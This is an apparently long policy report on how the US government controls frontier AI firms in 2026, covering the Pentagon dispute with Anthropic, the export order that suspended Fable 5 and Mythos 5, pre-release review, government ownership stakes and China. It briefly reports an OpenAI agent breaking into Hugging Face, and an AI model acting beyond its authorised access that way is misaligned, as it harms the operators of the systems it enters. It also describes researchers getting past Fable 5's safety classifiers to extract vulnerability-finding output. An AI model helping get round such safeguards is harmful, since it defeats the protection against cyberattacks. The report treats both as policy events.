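The hardest case for Anthropic is a use that the customer can't postpone. For example, hundreds of drones might approach an American warship when Claude controls part of the ship's defences and the crew can't approve each shot in time. If some of the drones' support aircraft had people on board, the ban on lethal autonomous warfare might apply, but the crew would have no time to ask Anthropic for an exception.

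In that case a supplier should not be able to withhold permission, though it need not accept every use in advance. The two sides could agree on an exception for defence against incoming attacks, or the Navy could use another product. For decades, ships have had guns that fire automatically at incoming missiles without a language model. But if the Navy has already built its defences around Claude, Anthropic has to give long notice before refusing and help with the transition. Amodei's offer of help partly met this requirement.

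A second difficulty would arise if every leading AI firm adopted the same two limits. Each firm would be making an ordinary commercial choice, but together they would leave the Pentagon with no supplier. The firms would then hold a real veto, which Anthropic's argument would protect, and the government could reasonably ask Congress for the power to compel them to supply it, with safeguards. In practice, most of Anthropic's competitors accepted the Pentagon's terms.

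### What OpenAI and others accepted

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the government's break with Anthropic. According to the parts of the contract OpenAI published, the Pentagon may use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but the models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. After public criticism, the two sides added a term saying that the Pentagon would not intentionally use the models for domestic surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies.

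OpenAI also kept some technical control. It provides the models only through the cloud, runs its own safety systems and involves engineers with security clearances. Amodei called these arrangements "safety theater" in an internal message that leaked to the press.

OpenAI's weapons clause is clearly weaker than Anthropic's because it relies on existing rules, and Pentagon policy requires appropriate human judgement over the use of force but doesn't ban autonomous weapons. OpenAI maintains that the contract fixes those rules as they stood at signing, so the Pentagon can't loosen the clause by rewriting its policy. The amended surveillance clause comes close to what Anthropic wanted and covers purchased data. How much it protects Americans depends heavily on the word "intentionally", because an agency could collect information about many of them while looking for foreigners.

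OpenAI's terms also raise a question about the appeals court's reasoning. OpenAI runs its own safety systems in the cloud, so it can block a request while the Pentagon is using the model, which Anthropic can't do with the Claude models on the Pentagon's systems. If the danger is that a supplier can deny a function, OpenAI has more power to do so. The Pentagon evidently trusts OpenAI more, or minds a restriction less when the company has also agreed to all lawful uses.

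Other firms conceded at least as much. Musk's xAI had reportedly accepted the all-lawful-uses standard before Anthropic's deadline. Hegseth's January memorandum applied to every AI contract, so the seven companies that signed agreements in May presumably accepted some version of the clause. One of them was Google, which had withdrawn from Project Maven in 2018. A group of OpenAI and Google employees, acting in their personal capacities, nonetheless filed a brief in support of Anthropic.

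### The NSA and the Mythos model

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to its new model, Mythos, to find and fix software weaknesses. Anthropic briefed senior officials beforehand and later gave government partners access. The California ruling cites news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA began deploying Mythos at about this time, and that the White House budget office was preparing rules for other agencies to use it. On 17 April Amodei met senior White House officials to discuss working together on the model.

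Because the appeals court had left the designation under the 2018 law in force on 8 April, one part of the Pentagon was removing Anthropic's older models while another, the NSA, was reportedly starting to use its newest one. The six-month phase-out can't easily explain the NSA's adoption of a new model, since it was meant for products already in use. The government gave Lin no evidence to explain why it would work with a company it considered an intolerable risk.

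The episode suggests that the Pentagon depended on Anthropic more for some tasks than for others. It could switch to OpenAI or Google within months for ordinary office and planning work. But the NSA apparently thought Mythos was worth having for finding weaknesses in software, despite the designation. An agency that defends government networks can't wait a year for a competitor to catch up if foreign hackers might get a similar model sooner.

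Anthropic depended little on the Pentagon's money. Its agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, but the company feared that the full set of orders would make it lose "multiple billions" in 2026 revenue alone. Most of the revenue at risk came from other customers. More than 100 businesses contacted Anthropic in alarm, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. The government could therefore threaten at least ten times as much revenue as it was paying Anthropic. Anthropic still refused, and kept refusing after a separate order in June forced it to suspend two new models.

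Not every company could afford that. Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to choose between accepting the secretary's demands and receiving a designation. If her colleagues' interpretation stands, OpenAI could face that choice the first time it disagrees with the Pentagon about what counts as intentional surveillance.

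## Control over release: export orders and pre-release review in the United States

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that invites AI firms to submit their most powerful models for government review. Ten days later, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models it had just released. American firms still formally decide when to release a model, but since June the two leading firms have each had to negotiate a release with the government.

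### Executive Order 14409

The order is mainly about cybersecurity. In April, Anthropic's Mythos had found weaknesses in software that human experts had been checking for decades, and officials wanted time to strengthen government networks, banks and utilities before such models spread. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives the full text. Section 3 told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency to set up a review within 60 days, roughly as follows:

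1. The director of the NSA decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model", based on classified tests of its ability to carry out cyber operations.
2. The developer may then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days.
3. The developer and the government together select "trusted partners", who get early access so that they can protect critical infrastructure.

The 30 days end when the developer gives the model to trusted partners, which may be well before the public gets it. The order doesn't specify who can be a trusted partner or how long partners have the model before its public release.

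Section 3 also states that nothing in it authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. Officials therefore cannot use section 3 as the legal basis for a licence, but the clause does not ban licensing altogether. Section 5 of the order preserves the powers that agencies have under other laws, such as the Commerce Department's existing power over exports.

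### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 was for the general public and had much stronger safeguards. Mythos 5 went only to a small group of organisations that would use it to defend software. Fable 5's safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block those that look dangerous. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests too, so that someone who got slightly past them would still be far from the model's most dangerous abilities.

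Anthropic's relations with the security agencies were already poor. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that the government had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to the earlier Mythos model, and that Anthropic later added about 50 more. One of the additions was reportedly a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said the firm cut off a telecoms company soon after the government asked it to. The NSA was reportedly pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

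Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software weaknesses. Amazon told Anthropic, and on 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials during a call about something else. They urged him to contact the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did that day. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

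Anthropic and the government disagree about what happened on 12 June. Officials say they spent hours asking the company to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a "national security threat" that it didn't explain. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg story reprinted by News Times (2026). Both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

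Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone, including American citizens, whose use the letter did not prohibit.

A ban on foreigners poorly matched the danger that officials described. If Anthropic had been able to separate foreign users from Americans, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5, while a cyber defender in an allied country could not. Anthropic was already blocking foreign adversaries. But the export order achieved what officials had first requested, the models' complete withdrawal. Officials probably relied on export law because Congress has never given them direct power to recall an AI model.

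### The legal basis

The Commerce Department probably acted under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The act lets the department privately inform a company by letter that it needs a licence for a particular activity. Officials have often sent such letters to companies selling chips or chipmaking equipment to specific Chinese customers. The letter to Anthropic was unprecedented because it covered every foreign national in the world.

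Six days after the order, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives asked Lutnick to justify it. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026), cites a rule about technology that foreign military intelligence might use. They asked what evidence showed an unacceptable risk of such use and whether the department had tested other companies' models against the same standard. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was "on very shaky legal ground", partly because users of an online service never receive the model itself.

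The Export Control Reform Act exempts the department's decisions from the statute normally used to challenge federal agencies in court, so Anthropic would probably have had to argue that the order went beyond the act or violated the Constitution. It had already sued the Pentagon over the supply-chain risk designation, but this time it complied and negotiated. A lawsuit might have taken months, during which its competitors would have been selling their best models.

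### How the models came back

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to organisations on an approved list, which he could change "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day.

According to a second letter from Lutnick, which Reuters saw and DW summarised, Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to restore the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's analysis, points out that the letter sets no criteria for restoring them and gives Anthropic no right to notice, a hearing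 or an appeal.

The government had reportedly demanded safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts think is impossible with current technology, but it settled for less. Anthropic trained a new classifier that, in over 99% of cases, blocks the technique Amazon reported, though it also blocks more harmless coding requests. Anthropic also promised the government early access to future models, staff to help test them and computing power for joint research.

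Much of the outside evidence suggests that the reported bypass was not very dangerous. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same weaknesses. Amazon's report included one demonstration of exploiting a weakness, and every model Anthropic tested could reproduce it, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, which an American export order can't restrict. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed a letter calling the threat overstated. Officials could reply that they were worried about the next bypass, because if Fable 5 had the abilities of Mythos 5 behind imperfect safeguards, a harmless bypass might have been a sign that a worse one was possible.

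### Amazon's part in the decision

The dispute began with Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, rents it computing power and sells access to its models. Amazon also had early access to Mythos through Project Glasswing. According to Herrera and Nolan, Jassy told Bessent that the cyber abilities of every leading firm's models worried him. The suspension hurt Amazon's investment, so a purely commercial motive is unlikely, though nobody has shown that Jassy expected the government to react as it did.

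Amazon had no authority to suspend Fable 5 everywhere, but it had technical knowledge and direct access to senior officials. A source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the launch several times and the government hadn't objected. Government experts had helped test the safeguards for weeks. Calls from Amazon and other companies changed the government's position within about a day. A frontier AI firm may therefore need to satisfy its cloud provider as well as the government before a release.

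Cloud companies may soon have a more formal influence. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for how serious a bypass is. The draft scale rates a bypass by how much it adds to what people can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could use it in a real attack and how easy it is to find. If Anthropic's tests are right, the June bypass would score low on the first measure. Anthropic hopes that governments will use the scale to decide when to intervene, which would give the three cloud companies a role in setting the threshold.

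### The staged release of GPT-5.6

Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of its next model, GPT-5.6, after the company had been showing it to the government for about a month. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* reports that the request was meant to let intelligence agencies look for threats before hostile governments and criminals could use the model.

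On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had approved each of them, while OpenAI said only that it had told the government they were taking part. OpenAI added that this kind of process should not "become the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from cyber defenders and other users.

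The Commerce Department's AI testing centre then examined the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. On 8 July Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light", and the model became public the next day. A White House official denied any approval, saying "no such permission is required or granted". But OpenAI had also said it received a green light, according to Fortune (2026), and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made many changes during the talks.

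| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| When the government stepped in | Three days after release | Before release |
| How it did so | Order with criminal and civil penalties | Request |
| Who had access in the meantime | No customers at first; listed organisations could use Mythos 5 from 26 June | About 20 companies |
| When the public had access | Lost Fable 5 on 12 June; regained it on 1 July | 9 July, 13 days after the limited launch |

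OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary. No order required it to wait, but it had just seen what could happen to a firm that refused. The export order to Anthropic may well explain why OpenAI accepted a restriction it openly disliked. It can't explain all of OpenAI's cooperation, because OpenAI had begun showing GPT-5.6 to officials before Anthropic received the order.

### A framework that few have read

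The White House says it finished the voluntary framework by its deadline at the start of August. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that officials showed companies the final version at an August meeting but didn't let them scan or photograph it, so attendees have to rely largely on memory.

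People briefed on the framework told Axios that it applies to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks, but that it doesn't clearly define either condition. They said that during the 30-day review, which involves officials from several agencies, models must stay in high-security environments and detailed logs must show who uses them. They also said companies were encouraged to submit models that are nearly ready for release rather than early versions.

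The framework excludes open models, which is a strange gap if the aim is to keep dangerous abilities from criminals. A developer can't recall an open model's weights once they are public, so a review before release would be more useful for an open model than for a closed one. However, many of the strongest open models are Chinese, and a voluntary American scheme could do little about those.

The public still knows little about the framework. In September the government released 132 pages in response to a lawsuit by the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project, but Marcus (2026) found in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they revealed very little. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the White House refused in early November to produce key documents despite an agreement with the group. Conner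 (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that it is also unclear whether the framework prevents firms from sharing models with foreign governments, which matters to Europeans who lost access in June.

### The government's case

The government's best argument for controlling release is that defenders need a head start. A model that finds security weaknesses helps both attackers and defenders, but repairing a hospital network takes longer than breaking into it. If defenders get the model a month earlier, they can fix some of the weaknesses before attackers find them. An administration official told Axios that models as capable as Mythos would have to go through the administration so that it could make sure the national security agencies were ready.

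According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to the president, said the government imposed the export controls reluctantly after Amodei refused to act, and that they were unrelated to the Pentagon dispute. Access was restored after 18 days, which gives his account some support, since a government that mainly wanted to punish Anthropic could have kept the controls in place. But Sacks had attacked the company for months, and the government has never published its technical evidence.

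Many critics accept that the government should sometimes be able to stop a release. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic supported such a power if a law sets out a fair and transparent process. In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) even criticised the executive order for leaving its review voluntary. These critics disagree with the administration mostly about who should write the rules and whether courts should be able to review how officials apply them.

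### Licensing, or a partnership with the leading firms?

Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the government now licenses frontier models in all but name. He accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but objects to giving any president such power without public rules. In his view, no single step amounts to licensing, but the export order pressures firms to comply with every later "request". He warns that a president could secretly give one political party early access to a model before an election, or delay a competitor of a company his family had invested in. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank well to the right of Conner's, also calls the system de facto licensing in *What Should Be Done* (2026).

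J. Benton Heath, a legal scholar, sees more of a partnership. In Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, he describes the United States as a "chokepoint state", which governs by controlling access to things that others need and uses that control to reward allies, punish enemies and set rules. His argument about AI has three steps:

1. The order lets the government and a few developers decide together who gets the most powerful models first, possibly for an indefinite period.
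2. The White House gains influence over a major industry without asking Congress for a new law.
3. The leading firms gain official standing as "trusted partners", which helps them keep competitors out, so they have good reason to volunteer.

Conner's account fits the events of June better than Heath's. Heath, who published four days before the suspension, expected leading firms to welcome executive discretion as long as they were confident of their influence. Anthropic was worth $965 billion and had worked with the government on the order, but it lost its best product in an afternoon. In September Lutnick sounded more like a regulator than a partner when he said he trusted the company again because "they've done what we asked", according to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026).

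Heath's account fits the August framework better. Fortune (2026) reports that the three leading labs commented on the draft, while smaller ones didn't learn what was in it. Stan (2026) notes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. But the framework exempts open models from review, and a scheme designed to protect the leading firms would be unlikely to exempt some of their cheapest competitors.

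The two accounts can both be true if they describe different decisions. The administration has shown that it can stop a release, and the leading firms have helped write the rules for ordinary cases. The most useful new evidence would be the government's response to a firm that declined the review and released a covered model anyway. If the government did nothing, the White House could fairly call the framework voluntary.

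### State laws

States have taken a more public approach. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks, protects whistleblowers and requires reports of serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, with a 72-hour reporting deadline and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The act covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028, becoming the first state to do so, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

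These laws rely on disclosure, incident reports and audits rather than state approval before release. They would not have stopped Anthropic from launching Fable 5, nor could they have protected it from the export order. But a developer can read them, argue in court about what they mean and know that its competitors face the same duties. They also cover public incident reporting, for which Axios found no process in the final version of the federal framework. That gap became more obvious after an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

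The federal government may try to overturn the state rules in court. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. If the task force got these three laws struck down before Congress passed a federal one, the main US rules for releasing a frontier model would be in a document that most developers have never seen.

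## Public money, ownership stakes and nationalisation

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and persuaded OpenAI to delay a third, without owning shares in either company. It does own shares in other technology companies, and President Trump said that month that it might take stakes in AI firms too. Public money can give a government a claim on a firm's profits and occasionally a say in its decisions. It also gives the firm leverage over the government, because officials who have put money into a company have a reason to keep it from failing.

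### What Washington got from Intel, Nvidia and Stargate

In August 2025 the struggling chipmaker Intel agreed to issue the US government 433.3 million shares, or 9.9% of the company, for $8.9 billion. The price of $20.47 a share was about 17% below the market price that day. The money came from grants that the government had already awarded Intel for chip factories and secure military chips but had not yet paid out. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) describes this as a common pattern in Trump's second term.

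The shares carry votes, but the government agreed to cast them with Intel's board on most matters. It got no board seat or special right to information, but it did get an option to buy another 5% of Intel at $20 a share if Intel's stake in its chip-manufacturing business falls below 51%, which would make selling the factories more expensive. In return for its stake, the government dropped many of the conditions on Intel's grants, including construction milestones, and so gave up some control over what Intel builds.

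NOTUS's *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants* reports that Intel's share price rose fourfold between the deal and June 2026, which would make the government's full stake worth roughly $35 billion. Trump's influence over Intel didn't come from the shares, because two weeks before the deal he had publicly demanded that its chief executive resign over investments in China, and he dropped the demand after the two met.

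Nvidia agreed to give the US government part of its revenue instead of an ownership stake. In August 2025 it promised 15% of its revenue from selling H20 chips in China, in return for export licences. In December Trump allowed sales of the more powerful H200 in return for 25% of the revenue. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and in January 2026 the administration instead imposed a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips entering the United States. The tariff applies to H200s made in Taiwan because they pass through the country for testing on their way to China.

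The arrangement produced little money at first. Beijing discouraged companies from buying the H20, and Nvidia told investors in February 2026 that it had not yet earned anything from H200 sales to China. But the arrangement changes Washington's incentives. The Treasury now earns more when Nvidia sells more of these chips to China, even though export controls are supposed to keep powerful chips away from Chinese AI developers.

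The US government has not invested in Stargate, the $500 billion data-centre plan, and owns no stake in it. The first equity investors were SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, a fund backed by the government of Abu Dhabi. A foreign government therefore gained a financial claim on a project that President Trump had announced at the White House. Trump endorsed the project and promised to use emergency powers to get power plants built, and in July 2025 he ordered agencies to speed up permits for large data centres. By September 2025 OpenAI and its partners had announced sites that they expected to cost more than $400 billion. Builders have borrowed much of the money, and lenders are relying on OpenAI to earn enough to pay for the computing power.

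In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that a federal "backstop" could make this borrowing cheaper. After an outcry she withdrew the remark, Sam Altman wrote that the company did not want government guarantees for its data centres, and the White House adviser David Sacks ruled out a bailout. But the month before, OpenAI had asked the White House to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres. Officials may find it harder to refuse an AI company a bailout once government agencies depend on its models.

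### The proposals of 2026

Altman first suggested a government stake in AI firms to Trump in early 2025, according to NOTUS, and raised it again with officials in spring 2026. The firms would give up the shares voluntarily, and the government might use the returns to pay every household a dividend. On 5 June Trump confirmed the talks, describing "concepts where pieces could be given to the American public", and said he would probably meet the large developers the following week (Deutscher, 2026, *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*).

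Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, wanted much more. His office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* proposes a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares. A seven-member commission would hold the shares and use their voting rights to block decisions that hurt the public. The president would nominate its members from a bipartisan list from Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), the bill covers AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales and makes those with other lines of business separate their AI business from the rest.

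Sanders promises an initial payment of about $1,000 a year to each American. Five percent of a $7 trillion fund would be $350 billion a year, enough to pay that amount to about 340 million residents. But the fund may not sell its shares, and Sanders told reporters that the money would come from dividends, so the companies would have to pay out 5% of their market value every year. OpenAI and Anthropic pay no dividends, and Microsoft and Alphabet have recently paid about 1% or less.

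In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI executives had suggested giving the US government 5% of the company, a stake worth $42.6 billion at OpenAI's March valuation (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government*). Other developers might also contribute 5%. The plan was at an early stage and might need an act of Congress.

Anthropic seems to have stayed out of talks about a government stake. A source told NOTUS in June that the company was not discussing equity with the administration, and The Next Web's *Anthropic and the Trump administration deny discussing a government stake* notes that a similar denial in July also came from an unnamed source. Amodei has written that if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour, the government could pay for income support by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the capital gains tax. He also mentioned giving everyone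 a capital account, so he does not oppose spreading ownership in itself.

Administration officials disagreed about where any shares should go. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly wanted to put them in Trump Accounts, the investment accounts for children that Congress created in 2025, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund, according to eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom*. Sacks, who had by then left his post as AI czar, opposed any government stakes and called Sanders's plan a "stupidity tax", as Ma (2026) reports in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*.

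By late August nobody had transferred any shares. Zuckerman's *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* still discussed the fund as an idea, and Sanders's bill had little chance in a Republican Congress.

### What a 5% non-voting stake would do

The reports about OpenAI's offer don't say whether the shares would carry votes. Suppose they don't, and that a firm worth $850 billion eventually earns $40 billion a year before tax, pays the 21% federal corporate tax and distributes half the rest to shareholders.

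| | Amount per year |
|---|---|
| Corporate tax | $8.4 billion |
| Profit after tax | $31.6 billion |
| Dividends to all shareholders | $15.8 billion |
| The government's 5% of those dividends | $0.79 billion |

The dividend comes to about $2.30 per American. The government would also own 5% of the profits the firm kept, which should raise the value of the government's shares, but ordinary taxation brings in more than ten times as much cash. The stake would give the government no say over which models the firm releases or who may use them. US Steel's "golden share" does roughly the reverse. The government demanded it before approving the company's merger with Japan's Nippon Steel, and it lets officials veto plant closures and some other decisions.

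If a safety agency imposed a testing rule that reduced the firm's value by 10%, or $85 billion, the government's stake would lose $4.25 billion. Nat Purser of the advocacy group Public Knowledge warned in NOTUS that a government in this position might become less willing to impose or enforce such rules. With the half-share Sanders wants, the loss would be $42.5 billion, but his commission could use its votes to make the firm run the tests without any rule.

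An ownership stake gives the government more reason than taxes do to prefer one firm to another, although the government already has some conflict of interest because it loses tax revenue when a profitable firm earns less. If a regulator's decision moved $85 billion in value from several small developers to a large one in which the government held 5%, total tax receipts might hardly change, while the government's stake would gain $4.25 billion. Taking 5% of every leading developer would reduce this bias among them, but officials would still have a reason to protect all of them from newcomers and from free open models.

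That may be part of the attraction for the firm. Existing shareholders gain from giving away 5% if it spares them regulation that would have cost more than 5% of the company's value. Kalash (2026) says in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* that a small stake could become "political insurance", although he favours one with strict conditions. A separate fund would hold the shares, with limited or no voting rights, and the firms would get no preference in procurement, no protection from competition or liability law, and no automatic rescue.

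These rules would keep the agency that regulates AI from also managing the shares. They would do less to address the conflict of interest of the president, who appoints regulators and would like voters to receive large dividends. Sanders's bill would also ban bailouts, which could stop the fund from rescuing a firm. But a later Congress could still rescue the firm with other money, and households that had come to expect an annual payment would want Congress to do so.

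Most of the usual models for such a fund had a different purpose. Norway's government invests oil revenue in thousands of companies around the world to make the country less dependent on oil. Sanders's fund would have to keep its AI shares, so its income would fall just when an AI slump was hurting the rest of the economy. OpenAI's policy paper proposed a more diversified fund.

### Soft nationalisation and its stages

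A government that owns no part of an AI firm can still gain far more control over it than a passive stake would provide. This is the central idea of *Soft Nationalization*, a 2024 report by the AI research group Convergence Analysis. The report predicts that the US government will want more control over AI as it becomes more important to national security, but will avoid a full takeover because that would be costly, legally difficult and bad for innovation. It expects officials to combine milder measures instead, such as security requirements, oversight of firms and contracts, and to add more as the perceived danger grows.

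The Cairo Review turns a similar idea into four stages.

| Stage | What the government does | American evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Requires reports, tests models and tracks large computing clusters | Voluntary federal testing; incident reports under state law |
| Conditional permission | Influences which models firms release and to whom | The export order against Anthropic; the staged launch of GPT-5.6 |
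| Operational integration | Brings development into secure facilities and directs computing power to its own priorities | Models on classified networks; Anthropic engineers working inside the NSA |
| Takeover | Takes formal control of a firm | None |

The evidence fits the second stage and parts of the third. The government has imposed conditional permission on the two leading firms, though mostly through improvised orders and requests. Operational integration is much less complete. There is no public evidence that the government decides how OpenAI or Google divides its computing power between customers and the state.

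The order of the stages is less convincing. The Pentagon had Claude on classified systems long before anyone in Washington tried to stop a release. The first stage is also still unfinished, because no federal law requires frontier firms to report their training runs. Biden ordered such reports in 2023 under the Defense Production Act, but Trump revoked the order. Governments can also reverse direction, as the Pentagon did in 2026 when it removed Claude from its systems and became less integrated with one of the leading firms.

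The term "soft nationalisation" can also make ordinary regulation sound like a step towards seizure. Regulators must approve every new type of airliner before it carries passengers, and agreements with the airlines let the US Air Force call on commercial planes in an emergency. On the four-stage scale, American airlines reached the third stage decades ago, and they have stayed private.

The Cairo Review lists four events that could push Washington further toward nationalisation: a model with plainly dangerous abilities, a major advance that officials learn about too late, military dependence on frontier models, or a shock such as a Chinese breakthrough. Mythos was arguably the first of these, and officials responded by controlling access to it. This is some evidence against the idea that one alarming model would lead to a government takeover.

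A takeover would face serious legal obstacles. The Constitution requires the government to pay fair compensation for property it takes. At their 2026 valuations of $852 billion and $965 billion, OpenAI and Anthropic together would cost about $1.8 trillion. The president probably couldn't order a takeover without Congress. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled that he needed authority from Congress.

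### Should there be one state-led project?

Some people think Washington should go further and bring the leading developers into a single project. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that some form of government project would exist by 2027 or 2028. He expected AI to become superintelligent, or far more capable than any human, soon afterwards. He thought the firms might join more or less voluntarily, without the government having to seize them, and work with it as defence contractors do, while a few hundred core researchers moved to a secure site.

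His main arguments concern security and authority. He argues that a start-up can't protect its model weights from a determined foreign intelligence service, whereas a government can vet staff, guard buildings and punish spies. He also argues that a company's chief executive should not command superintelligence if it would give its owner a decisive military advantage, because public institutions have elections, courts and a chain of command, which have constrained the holders of other powerful weapons.

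Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group, reached a tentative opposite conclusion in *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, also from 2024. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. They weigh three effects of combining Western projects into one:

- **Racing.** Western firms would stop racing each other, but China might see a single project as a greater threat and speed up its own.
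- **Security.** One project would have fewer sites to defend, but it would be a more valuable target. The government could also help several firms with their security without merging them.
- **Power.** The people in charge would have no domestic rival with comparable AI, so abuse would be easier to attempt and harder for outsiders to notice.

The first two effects could go either way, in their view, while the third is clearly bad, and it decides the matter for them.

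Aschenbrenner argues that the Constitution would restrain the project's power better than a board of directors restrains a company's. That is plausible for an agency that works in the open, but he also wants extreme secrecy, and Congress and the courts can't easily restrain a programme that most of their members know nothing about. Truman learned the details of the Manhattan Project only after he became president.

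Competition is also an imperfect check. Anthropic's refusal did little to limit what the military could do with AI, because OpenAI quickly took its place. But the public argument that followed led to a stricter surveillance clause in OpenAI's contract. If the state ran the only frontier project, a researcher with the same objection could resign but would have no competing lab to join.

Staffing a nationalised project would also be difficult. Many of the firms' researchers are not American citizens, and the government normally grants security clearances only to citizens. Others may not want to give up valuable shares or work on weapons. The Manhattan Project recruited European refugees and a British team, so a government can relax its rules when it badly needs people. But those scientists were working during a war with Germany and had no well-paid private laboratories to join instead.

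A state-led AI project would also cost far more than the Manhattan Project, which cost about $2 billion, or perhaps $35 billion in today's money. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together expect to spend around twenty times that on capital investment in 2026. The US government could not easily replace this money, so a state-led project would probably have to keep selling AI to the public, and officials would have to decide how much computing power to leave for paying customers.

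Rival governments would also react. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in their 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy* that an American Manhattan Project for AI would invite sabotage from countries that feared being dominated by it. The Cairo Review describes a milder reaction in 2026, when Chinese analysts took the Pentagon's clash with Anthropic as proof that Washington won't let private firms' safety commitments limit its use of AI. Aschenbrenner could reply that China will try to steal or sabotage American AI in any case. Even so, Washington could pay for better security at several private laboratories now without committing itself to a merger that would be very hard to undo.

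## China: how the party-state steers private AI firms

The Chinese government doesn't own most of the country's AI firms, but it has legal power over them. A 2017 statute obliges every organisation and citizen to cooperate with state intelligence work, and a company that refused could not count on an independent court to protect it. American politicians often call these firms arms of the state, and the law gives them some grounds. But the government pays the firms to do much of what it wants, and at least one of them tried to leave the country.

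### What the state owns

*Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path* (Cheng and Lim, 2025) examines how the Chinese state invests in private AI firms, regulates them and buys their products. Cheng and Lim collected ownership data on 15 companies that the science ministry had named AI "national champions" between 2017 and 2019, including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Tencent and Huawei. In December 2024 the state's average stake in these companies was 6.17%.

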